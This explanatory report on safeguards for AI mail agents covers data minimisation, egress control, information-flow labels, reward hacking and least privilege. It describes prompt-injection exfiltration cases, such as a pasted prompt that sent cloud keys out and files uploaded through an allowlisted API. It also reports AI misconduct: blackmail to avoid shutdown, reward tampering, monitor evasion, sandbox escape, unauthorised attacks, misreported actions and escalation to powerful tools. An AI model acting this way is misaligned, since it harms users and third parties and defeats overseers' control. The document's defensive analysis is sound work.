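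A list of forbidden data types can't express such norms, so Guo and colleagues wrote a separate rule for each task, naming the protected items and the people who must not receive them. They kept an item only if a language model, playing three people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy, judged the disclosure wrong every time, and a model also confirmed that a privacy law prohibited it. A human checker agreed with 94% of a sample of 157 protected items. One practical difficulty with the theory is that people don't always share the same norms. In one disagreement, the checker thought that a hotel's staff could properly receive some of a guest's preferences. A firm has to settle such questions for its own data before software can enforce the answers.

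An agent may also know a norm and break it, as Mythos 5 did in the reruns. *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025) describes an earlier study in which agents mostly answered correctly when asked whether a disclosure was appropriate, but still often leaked inappropriate information while carrying out a user's instructions. In the multi-agent experiments in *Got a Secret?* (2026), agents became more likely to share sensitive details after seeing other agents do so.

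### Withholding what the task does not need

The most direct safeguard is data minimisation, which means giving the agent only the data its task requires. If a customer asks when a contract expires, the mail assistant's search tool can return the date without the rest of the file. The assistant then can't disclose the customer's payment history, whether through a mistake, a planted instruction or an aim of its own.

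Agents don't reliably limit themselves in this way. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) measured whether agents obtained data outside the scope of their task, not whether they passed it on. All ten agents tested obtained such data, at rates from 7% for a small Llama model to 52% for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents that completed more tasks also tended to collect more out-of-scope data. The sample is small and the models are no longer new, but the result doesn't support the hope that more capable agents will collect less of it. The rate rose for every agent when the researchers counted only completed tasks, so some of the apparent restraint came from tasks the agents had refused or left unfinished.

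Instructing an agent to protect sensitive data only partly prevents exposure. *ToolMinimize* (2026) found that 81–88% of the tool calls made by three older models contained sensitive data that the tool didn't need. Privacy instructions reduced this to 36–76%, with little effect on the Llama model among the three. *ArguShield* (2026) found that relying on prompts alone reduced unauthorised disclosure but substantially lowered task success. It also notes that oversharing is hard to notice, because a call that includes too much data can still be valid and complete the task.

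*ToolMinimize* proposes placing a program between the agent and its tools. Before each call, the program identifies sensitive data in the arguments and considers how sensitive they are, how far the firm trusts the tool and whether the tool needs them. It then rewrites the call to contain the minimum. Restricting what the agent reads protects the data more, because data that never enter the prompt can't appear in a later message. AirGapAgent, a 2024 design summarised in *Loyal Agents* (2026), uses this approach against hostile third-party apps by limiting the agent to data relevant to its task.

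Data minimisation is difficult because it requires knowing in advance what a task needs. A question about an expiry date needs one field, but a dispute about a bill may need two years of payments and letters. Minimisation also can't protect the data the assistant does receive, which it can still send to the wrong person.

### Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

An agent rarely needs to see a password or key to use it. Software outside the model can hold the key and add it to each permitted request. Anthropic does something similar in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work on a user's computer. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files and operating system, while the user's credentials stay in the real computer's password store. The virtual machine receives a separate token with narrower rights for that session. Cancelling the token doesn't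 affect the user's credentials, and an attacker who steals the token gains much less than the user's full access.

This protects the key but does not stop the agent from using the access the key provides. If the search tool adds the database key to any request from the mail assistant, the assistant can still open the wrong customer's file without seeing the key. The firm also has to remove stray copies of keys. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it had found on the user's machine. A well-guarded password store would not have prevented this while that copy remained on the machine.

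### Separating memory between users and sessions

Kim and colleagues distinguish agents with no memory, agents that remember only the current session and agents that remember across sessions. An agent with more memory can learn a user's preferences but also has more private data to leak. The simplest protection is to delete everything when a session ends. When Claude runs code inside Anthropic's chat product, it uses a file system that exists only for that session, so later sessions cannot access the files.

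A mail assistant that handles long-running disputes needs memory. The firm can keep each customer's notes in a separate store and have ordinary software use the sender's verified address to open the right one before the model runs. Telling the model to ignore other customers' notes would be a much weaker safeguard, because those notes would already be in the prompt. The MemLeak experiments showed how data can leak between users when their memories share one pool.

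Separate stores for each user are not always enough. Shane Mac's agents all worked for him, but his bank balance still reached his company's Slack because the agents shared their connections. He needed a boundary between his private life and his work. Boundaries also prevent an assistant from using what it learned resolving one customer's problem to help another, unless someone first removes the personal details. And if a customer's email plants an instruction in that customer's store, a boundary won't stop the assistant from reading it again every time it opens the store.

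### Egress control and the pasted prompt

Withholding data does not help when the agent needs the data or when nobody knew the agent could reach it. Egress control is meant for these cases. It restricts where the agent may send data, through a rule enforced outside the model. An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why the rule has to be enforced there.

A researcher testing the company's defences sent an employee an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague. It contained a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine setup instructions, but the steps included opening the file on the employee's computer that held the keys to Amazon's cloud services, encoding the contents and sending them to an outside address. The employee pasted the prompt, and Claude sent out the keys in 24 of 25 runs of it.

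The figure measures how reliably one prompt worked, not how often employees fall for such emails. But it is strong evidence about the model's defences, which judge an action by what the user wants. Here the user had supplied the instruction, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic believes a human contractor would have carried out the same script. It concludes that only limits in the agent's environment work in this situation: a block on sending data to the outside address, whatever the reason, and a file boundary that stops the agent from reaching the keys.

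After the exercise, staff shared the prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it, until someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack and might act on it. Anthropic added a distinctive string of text to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. For the same reason, a firm investigating an attack on its mail assistant should keep the hostile email out of any folder the assistant reads.

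### Files that left through an approved address

Egress control usually relies on an allowlist of addresses that the agent may contact. Claude Cowork's allowlist included api.anthropic.com, the address of Anthropic's API, because the product can't work without it. An outside party then reported an attack that sent files out through that address.

The attack began with a malicious file in the folder that the user had opened to Claude. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the attacker's key to upload them through a file storage function at the approved address. The proxy, the program that checks outgoing traffic, allowed the request because its destination was on the list. The sandbox worked as designed, but the files still reached the attacker's account.

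Anthropic used to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, and now thinks of it as a grant of capabilities. The service at an approved address usually offers many functions to many account holders. When Anthropic approved the address so that Cowork could reach the model, it also allowed uploads to anyone's account. The mail assistant's firm would make the same mistake if it approved a file-sharing site for downloading customers' documents, because the assistant could then also upload documents to a stranger's folder. A narrower rule would allow only downloads, and only from the firm's own account.

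Anthropic's fix adds a proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy intercepts requests to Anthropic's service and passes only those that carry the session's own token, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data on the agent's behalf. The check has to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

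Anyone reviewing an allowlist should therefore check each address for functions that let the agent write something an outsider can read, such as uploads, comments, web forms and shared calendars. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, common destinations for leaks included WhatsApp, Google Docs and calendars. A firm might well approve all three for daily work, and a list of addresses would not stop the agent from putting a confidential note in a meeting invitation.

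### Output filters

An output filter inspects what the agent is about to send. The simplest kind searches for patterns, such as the 16 digits of a card number. An output filter works on any channel routed through it, and it can catch accidental leaks as well as theft because it doesn't depend on why the agent is sending the data.

Pattern-matching filters work best on the data that agents already protect best, such as card numbers, which have a fixed format. A guest's preferences or a note about a misdemeanour are harder to match because they can take any wording. An attacker can also disguise a recognisable secret. The prompt in Anthropic's exercise told Claude to encode the keys before sending them, so a filter looking for the usual key format could have missed them.

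A filter that uses a language model can take into account what a message means and who will receive it, but it needs information about the norms of the setting and will sometimes apply them wrongly. *Loyal Agents* reports that a 2025 design with one firewall for incoming manipulation and another for outgoing private data reduced both attacks and leaks without lowering the quality of the work. But filters of either kind act late. By the time the mail assistant drafts its reply, the out-of-scope data are already in its prompt and perhaps in its memory, where a filter on outgoing mail can't detect them.

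### Labels and the two directions of flow

An output filter can only estimate from the text whether a sentence is confidential. Labels like CaMeL's make this estimate unnecessary because they stay with data whenever the agent copies or combines it. The idea of labels that follow data comes from military computing.

*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) described mathematically what it means for a computer system to keep secrets. In the simplified version in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993), every program and file has a level, such as "unclassified" or "secret". A program may read files at its own level or below and write to files at its own level or above, so secrets cannot move to a lower level.

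The rule on writing exists because people run programs they can't fully trust. In Sandhu's example, Tom lets Dick read a private file but wants to keep it from Harry. Dick is loyal, but he uses a text editor that Harry wrote, and the editor secretly copies the file to a place where Harry can read it. Under the rule, a program running at the secret level can't write to an unclassified file, so the editor can't pass the contents to Harry. The rule applies to programs and not to Dick himself, whom Tom trusts to keep the secret. An agent that reads strangers' email is much like the text editor, since it works for the user but an outsider may have influenced what it does.

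Kenneth Biba reversed the model to protect information from corruption. Under the strict policy in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a program may read only information at least as trustworthy as itself and change only information no more trustworthy than itself. Untrusted information can therefore never flow into trusted files or decisions.

| Model | What its levels measure | A program may read | A program may write to | Information may flow |
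|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell and LaPadula | Secrecy | Its own level and below | Its own level and above | Upwards |
| Biba | Trustworthiness | Its own level and above | Its own level and below | Downwards |

The two rules conflict if a system uses a single label for both secrecy and trustworthiness. If the firm puts customer files at the top of one scale and strangers' emails at the bottom, Bell and LaPadula's rule would let text move between levels only upward, from an email into a customer's file, while Biba's would let it move only downward, from the file to the stranger. Enforcing both would stop all movement between levels, and the assistant could never answer an email. Sandhu's remedy is to give every item two independent labels, one for secrecy and one for trustworthiness.

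### The mail assistant with two labels

FIDES, a Microsoft system described by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applies this to AI agents. Its integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted". Its confidentiality label can be the set of people allowed to read an item, and when the agent combines two items, only people allowed to read both may read the result. If the assistant adds notes about customer B to a reply drawn from customer A's file, the permitted readers of the reply are

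{A, staff} ∩ {B, staff} = {staff}

so the reply can no longer go to A. Before each tool call that matters, ordinary software checks two rules. The integrity rule requires that only trusted material led to the call. The confidentiality rule requires that everyone who will receive the data is among their permitted readers.

With labels alone, the assistant could not send anything after reading an outsider's email, because everything it did afterwards would depend on untrusted text and the integrity rule would forbid sending. MITRE's 1977 report described the same problem in a variant of Biba's policy in which a program's level drops to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. Such a program can lose write access to files it needs to change. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work, as CaMeL does, but it hides only items that would change the conversation's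 labels.

Suppose the firm's staff ask the assistant to answer enquiries about contract dates, and customer A writes in. FIDES would handle the email in these steps:

1. The mail tool fetches the message. The software marks A's address as trusted, because the mail server has verified it, and the body as untrusted. It stores the body and shows the planning model only a placeholder.
2. As in the CaMeL plan, a second model reads the body and answers only "yes" or "no" to whether it asks for a contract date. The firm's policy can let this answer influence the next step, although it comes from untrusted text, because one word has no room for an instruction.
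3. The customer file tool fetches A's file, which only staff can edit, and labels it as trusted and readable by A and the staff.
4. The planning model drafts a reply containing the date and requests that the mail tool send it to A. The software checks both rules and sends the reply.

Changing the story shows which rule does the work.

| What happens | Integrity rule | Confidentiality rule |
|---|---|---|
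| Hidden text in an email gets the assistant to send A's file to an outsider | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Hidden text gets the assistant to delete A's correspondence | Blocks it | Does not apply |
| The assistant confuses two surnames and attaches B's file to its reply to A | Allows it | Blocks it |
| Old notes about B end up in a reply to A | Allows it | Blocks it, if the notes kept their label |
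| An employee pastes a stranger's prompt, which has A's file sent to the stranger | Allows it, because FIDES trusts the user's text | Blocks it |
| The assistant gives A the wrong expiry date | Allows it | Allows it |

A firm that enforced only the integrity rule would have a sound defence against hidden instructions in email, but it would still lose a customer's data in the cases of the two surnames, the old notes and the pasted prompt. Costa and colleagues note that the confidentiality rule doesn't prevent injection, and only ensures that an injected agent can't send data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

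Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o. Attackers succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its rules switched off and never with the rules on. The protection also considerably reduced the share of tasks completed. On office tasks with no attack, the ordinary agent completed 75%, an ordinary agent with labels and rules 37%, and FIDES 59%. On banking tasks, the figures were 99%, 38% and 53%. A stronger model, o1, used the placeholders better, and the models of late 2026 would probably do better still. All the attacks in these tests were injections, so the claim that labels also stop accidental leaks depends more on the logic of the rule and on correct labels than on measurement. The researchers also did not test the restriction to fixed answers.

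Correct labels are hard to ensure. If the customer database doesn't record who may read each file, or if an employee copies a paragraph into an unlabelled document, the software has nothing to check. The labels also follow only data that the agent passes on directly. Suppose the assistant answers most customers at once but refers anyone involved in a legal dispute to staff. An outsider who knows this and sees a customer get no immediate answer could guess that there is a dispute, although no message mentioned it. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would essentially mean forbidding the agent from taking any publicly visible action after it has read something secret.

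### Wrong answers and damage inside the boundary

Rules that stop secrets from leaking can still let people without clearance overwrite them. *MLS Example*, a university lecture on Bell and LaPadula's model, illustrates this with a military case. A general with top clearance can't email marching orders to a foot soldier who has none, because the information would flow down to a lower clearance level. But a corporal with no clearance can overwrite the war plan, because that information flows up.

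Customer A's wrong expiry date is a similar case. The assistant sends it to the right person, from the right file, through an approved channel, but A may still miss the deadline for giving notice. Data minimisation might contribute to such an error if the search tool returned the end date but withheld the clause on early notice.

Like CaMeL, FIDES doesn't by itself stop a hostile email from distorting a summary. In an example from Costa and colleagues, the email contains an instruction for the second model to leave the summary empty. The firm could require summaries to draw only on trusted sources, but then the assistant couldn't summarise mail from customers.

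A closed boundary also doesn't protect the files inside it. Anthropic acknowledges that a compromised Claude in Cowork could still damage anything in the folder that the user has opened to it. Cowork can limit this damage in a way that egress control can't, by opening a folder as read-only or by allowing changes but no deletions. If the mail assistant overwrites the renewal dates of 400 customers in the firm's own database, it breaks no egress rule because no data leave the firm.

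## Safeguards against misaligned goals

Limits on what the mail assistant can read and send do not change its goal. An assistant that had learned to aim for a low number of open enquiries could mark disputes as settled while customers were still waiting, without sending any file outside the firm. Developers can address the goal by fixing training tasks that reward cheating, training the model on principles and examples of good conduct, and testing for misconduct before release. A firm that buys the model can rarely change its training, but it can compare models, state limits in the prompt and run its own tests.

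### How training can reward cheating

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A task, its tools and its scoring rule together form an environment. If an environment gives full marks for something easier than the intended work, the model may learn to do that instead, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a programming model can write the expected test answers into its code without solving the problem.

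A common remedy is a monitor that deducts points when it detects a violation. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses what a model learns when the monitor is imperfect. The central condition can be written in one line. Let *R* be the reward for completing the task, *g* the amount by which breaking a rule raises the chance of completing it, *d* the chance that the monitor detects the violation, and *P* the penalty. Breaking the rule pays on average whenever

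*g* × *R* > *d* × *P*

Suppose that the mail assistant earns one point in training for each closed enquiry, and that sending complete files, which is a violation, makes closure 20 percentage points more likely. If the monitor detects 10% of violations and deducts one point for each one it detects, a violation gains 0.2 points and loses 0.1 on average, so training reinforces it. Raising the penalty to five points increases the average loss to 0.5, so training discourages violations. But if the model happens to write replies in a way that lets the monitor catch only 3% of violations, the average loss falls to 0.15 and training reinforces them again.

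Baum argues that a model trained like this can come to treat safety rules as obstacles to get around, when it should treat them as information about what its developers want. More training can then make the model less safe, because it gets better at evading the monitor. This argument is about incentives, and experiments are needed to determine how closely real training follows them.

### A model trained on 80 flawed environments

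Anthropic reported such an experiment on 31 August 2026. Its researchers trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 real environments. In some of these, a model had cheated during an actual training run, and in the rest, reviewers had found that cheating was possible. They then tested the model in simulated scenarios, in which another language model supplied all the tool results. Some scenarios drew on the incident at the UK AI Security Institute and on an unauthorised cyberattack by OpenAI models on the company Hugging Face.

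The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems, including those of third parties. It tampered with its own reward function, the program that scored it, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. It also gave advice on making bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader. The researchers ran the same security simulations on the model from before this training and on several models that Anthropic had already released, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

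The comparison with the earlier version of the same model is the strongest part of the experiment, because the two differ only in the added training. It is good evidence that rewarding a model for cheating can lead to much worse conduct than the cheating itself, but weaker evidence about ordinary training, where flawed environments are a small part of the mixture.

Anthropic's September assessment only partly supported its suspicion that leftover flaws of this kind had contributed to its security incidents. Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Examples of such reasoning appeared in training transcripts but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments were not directly rewarding it. The recklessness in the incidents more closely resembles the behaviour of the deliberately mistrained model.

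### Repairing the training tasks

Anthropic had started looking for flawed environments well before the incidents were discovered. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process.

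During that freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after repairs. The figure includes broken tasks and misconfigurations as well as reward hacking, so the share that taught models to cheat was smaller. But reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and some flawed environments go undetected. Staff were also producing new environments faster than the company's systems could vet them.

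Since no review finds all cheating, researchers are looking for ways to stop a model from learning much from the cheating it misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) direct what the model learns from each detected cheat into a separate set of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and delete that set afterwards. This also prevented cheats that the monitor had missed, although the researchers tested it only with small models and simple monitors.

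In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) train a model with prompts that explicitly ask it to cheat. The model then learns less of a tendency to cheat without being asked, presumably because cheating on request counts as following instructions.

A firm that tunes its own assistant can create the same problem on a small scale. If the firm selects prompts or training examples by how many enquiries the assistant closes, it rewards closing enquiries even when customers didn't get an answer. It would do better to score a sample of replies on whether they answered the question and followed the rules.

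### Training on reasons

In the best-known test of an agent's aims, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the agent read that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Many models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. According to Anthropic's summary of *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, whereas every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score. The work that followed the blackmail result is still the most detailed public account of how to train an agent's aims.

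In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) blame the blackmail mainly on a gap in safety training. At the time of the Claude 4 models, nearly all of that training was chat without tools. They think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on expectations it picked up from ordinary text, which includes many stories about badly behaved AI.

Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training to see what would close the gap, and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios, about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

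| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the test, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also discusses its ethical reasons | 29 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

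The advice data resembled the test least, because the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only discussed it, but it worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size that closely imitated the test. A model drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%, so nearly all the benefit came from the quality of the explanations.

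Training on imitations of the test reduced misconduct in its three scenarios but not in a separate automated audit. Anthropic trained two production models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on such imitations. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Anyone comparing models by a published test should therefore ask whether the developer trained on something similar.

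Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. Training on a large set of these reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks meant to teach harmlessness. The researchers don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating, so those environments still need to be repaired.

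One of their smaller findings was that Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude, perhaps because the trained character then had less influence on its behaviour. Newer models may not have this weakness, but a firm that gives its mail assistant another name, such as "Max", should test it under that name.

### How far good conduct carries over

By December 2026, another Anthropic researcher had given a gloomier assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

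The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious method, training on good behaviour in the situation of concern, generalises poorly. They succeeded after many rounds of revising the data, mostly with older and smaller models, and measured success with a few artificial dilemmas and an automated audit. Anthropic has applied their methods to every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards, but Opus 4.7 still attacked a real company during a security test.

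Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more hopeful results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents design training against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in longer audit conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat methods developed by 28 experienced researchers, who each spent up to eight hours on the work. But public benchmarks already existed for these failures, and developers can't use this approach against a failure that no one has thought to measure.

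Baum suggests why training may hold only in some contexts. A model that can tell alignment training apart from task training can learn to follow safety rules only during alignment training. It would then explain the rules correctly when asked but break them while working. This fits the gap between Mythos 5's answers and its behaviour in the AI Security Institute's reruns, although the momentum of a long task could also produce that gap.

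More varied training seems to help. When Anthropic added more alignment environments to reinforcement learning, biased reasoning became less common on a test held out of training, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rates among its production models. But other kinds of misconduct persist, and Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* presents case studies of models from several developers that sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used for monitoring AI. A buyer can reasonably expect a well-trained model to misbehave less often, but can't tell from the training which situations it fails to cover.

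### Limits written in the prompt

A firm can write limits into an agent's prompt at almost no cost. In their 2025 scenarios, Lynch and colleagues instructed the agent not to endanger people or use personal information as leverage. These instructions made misconduct less frequent but fell far short of eliminating it, and some models acknowledged the rule and broke it anyway.

Prohibitions have also worked only partly on later models. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports how often models cheated on programming problems that had no honest solution. With a prohibition, the rate fell from 37.5% to 20% for Mythos Preview and from 45% to 37.5% for Opus 4.6. On impossible tasks that required operating a computer's graphical interface, Opus 4.6 cheated more often with a prohibition (31.6%) than without one (24%). A firm should therefore compare its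 assistant's behaviour with and without a prohibition before relying on one.

Anthropic now asks people who test its models to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If a claim about the environment turns out to be false, as it did in the security incidents, the model has to work out what that means. An instruction still applies when the environment differs from what its author expected. "Do not open any file except the sender's" is therefore a better rule for the mail assistant than "You can only open the sender's file", which a fault in the search tool could make untrue.

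The prompt should also give the assistant an acceptable way to leave a task unfinished. This change helped most in Anthropic's reruns of Mythos 5. The firm can tell the mail assistant to hand staff any enquiry it can't settle, and should count each handover as a correct outcome when it measures performance.

### Why tests before release missed the 2026 incidents

Developers look for misconduct before release by placing a model in simulated situations where misconduct would help it. Before the incidents at Anthropic, such tests had found milder forms of the same misconduct. For instance, Mythos Preview had used low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials. But Anthropic says its audits did not reveal misconduct as severe as that in the incidents, because it had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved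 within the permitted scope.

Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs in Anthropic's later replica. At that rate, three runs would have had a more than 99% chance of revealing the problem (1 − 0.18³ ≈ 0.994). However, the situation itself seldom occurred. Anthropic's original search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, which comprised six runs. A handful of runs of an exercise with no permitted solution would therefore have been enough to reveal the problem, while many more runs of ordinary exercises would have added little.

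A firm that tries the mail assistant on a thousand routine enquiries learns a lot about the assistant's mistakes but very little about its aims, because a routine enquiry gives it no reason to break a rule. A better test blocks the permitted way to complete the task, for example by making the customer database unavailable or putting the answer in a file that the assistant is not allowed to open.

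A model may also behave well because it is being tested. OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it forms a representation of its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards, whether it values approval for its own sake or seeks it to protect another objective. Versions of several leading models saved during training have reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward, without special prompting. Either kind of reward-seeking model could score well on a test of conduct, so passing shows less about a model's aims than failing does.

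### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Failures can lead a developer to hold a model back. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it kept to what the user had authorised, and the other whether it reported the actions it had taken. The two faults are worse together, because a user may never learn of an unauthorised action that the agent leaves out of its report, and so can't correct it.

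In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), Jackson credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but argues that a private company should not make that decision. The objection matters to buyers because OpenAI both set the standard and judged whether the model met it. The episode is evidence that OpenAI's tests can detect a worse model and that the company will sometimes act on the results, but it doesn't show how safe the released models are. It also undermines the assumption that each new version has better goals than the last, so a firm should repeat its own tests of conduct before every upgrade.

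### Good aims do not replace the other safeguards

An agent with good aims would still need protection against error and manipulation. Even if training had succeeded completely, and the mail assistant always pursued what the firm had authorised within limits the firm would accept, it could confuse two customers with the same surname. It could also answer an impostor whose email convincingly imitated a customer's, because it would be trying to help that customer, as the firm wants.

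An attack can even depend on the agent's loyalty to its user, as the pasted prompt in Anthropic's exercise did. An agent can also be careless with data without having a bad goal. The agent that copied an applicant's misdemeanour into an email was writing the full update the recruiting coordinator had requested.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes cases that the company considers much less severe than the security incidents. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and in other cases worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The company reports minimal real-world effects. Better aims should help prevent the workarounds, which are closer to overeager actions, but they would not have prevented the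 form submission if it was simply a misjudgement.

Good goals give an agent some protection against attackers who want something obviously harmful, but little against requests that look ordinary, such as asking for a copy of a contract.

### Resistance to injection does not show good aims

A low attack success rate doesn't prove that an agent is trustworthy in general, though a seller may present it that way. An agent can resist attackers and still exceed its authority while doing its user's work. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, both discussed earlier, resisted almost all planted instructions when an attacker had only one attempt. Yet with no attacker involved, Opus 4.7 acted against a real company in most reruns, and GPT-5.2 often sent outsiders messages that its user had not authorised.

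Training for one property might weaken the other. The notice that deterred Opus 4.7 from most of its attacks appeared on the target company's own system, so it was text from an outsider with no authority to assign the model a task. A model that had learned to ignore everything outsiders write might have ignored the notice too. Developers need a model to reject an outsider's orders but respect an outsider's refusal of access, and a benchmark that counts only obeyed instructions doesn't measure whether a model does both.

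The firm therefore needs two test mailboxes for its assistant. The first contains emails with planted instructions. In the second, all the mail is genuine, but the assistant has a target for closing enquiries, and the mail includes a dispute it has no authority to settle. If the assistant ignores every planted instruction in the first mailbox but marks the dispute in the second as closed, a better injection filter won't fix the problem.

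## What sandboxes and narrow permissions cover

Sandboxes and narrow permissions limit what an agent can do, so they limit the damage from every kind of failure. A mail assistant with no tool for closing disputes can't close one, whether it is chasing a target, has misread the customer or is obeying an instruction hidden in the message. Firms often credit these safeguards with covering every kind of failure, but they don't make the agent go wrong less often or protect what it can still reach.

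### The same cap for every cause

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI companies, says that a planted instruction may have little effect on a tightly sandboxed agent with few permissions. The same instruction could lead to data theft or unauthorised changes if the agent can reach most of a computer's files and its stored passwords.

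The expected damage from an agent can be written as

*E* = Σᵢ *nᵢ* × *Dᵢ*

where *nᵢ* is the number of failures expected from cause *i* and *Dᵢ* is the damage each one does. A boundary lowers *D* for all causes at once and leaves each *n* as it was.

Suppose the firm has 10,000 customers, and in a year the mail assistant opens files it shouldn't 20 times by mistake, three times because of hidden instructions and twice because it is overeager. With unrestricted access, any of these 25 failures could expose the whole register. If the search tool opens only one file per enquiry, they expose at most 25 files in total, and the firm doesn't need to know what caused each failure. To reduce the number of failures as well, the firm needs safeguards aimed at the causes, such as customer numbers to prevent mistakes and a fixed plan to guard against hidden instructions.

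### Least privilege

Narrow permissions apply the principle of least privilege, which is that a program should have only the access its job requires. But according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent typically has the same access to all its tools whether or not the current task needs them.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give the example of a programming assistant connected to GitHub, a service that stores code. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one project. But a common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every project its user can access. In one reported attack, an instruction planted in a public project got an agent to read its user's private projects and publish them. A token limited to reading the one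 project would have prevented this, but it would also have stopped the agent from fixing some code, the user's next task.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which permissions can be narrowed. The mail assistant's firm could apply them as follows.

| What the firm limits | Rule for the mail assistant | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
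| The tools it can see | It can read mail, search customer files and send replies, but not delete anything | It sends a file to the wrong customer |
| Whether this step needs the tool | It can't open a customer file to answer a newsletter | It opens the wrong file for a genuine enquiry |
| What it passes to the tool | It can reply only to the address that wrote in | It sends the writer somebody else's file |
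| What the tool returns | A search returns the expiry date without the rest of the file | It takes the expiry date for the last day to give notice |
| What it hands to another agent | A translating agent gets the letter and no customer files | The translation is wrong |

An agent with broad permissions could in theory choose the least powerful tool that suffices on its own initiative. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this in 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three modest tools and three more powerful ones, and any one of them could complete it. Six of the 11 models used a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%.

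The researchers also made the modest tools fail with temporary faults, such as connection errors. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only five tasks, but it switched to a powerful tool in 13 tasks after trying one modest tool and in 35 after trying two, although a third modest tool was still available. Instructions in the prompt had only a limited effect once tools had failed. Newer models may choose better, but the agent that deleted PocketOS's database also picked up a more powerful token after its own credentials failed. A firm should therefore remove tools that its agent doesn't need, because an agent that has only been told to avoid them may use them when its work stalls.

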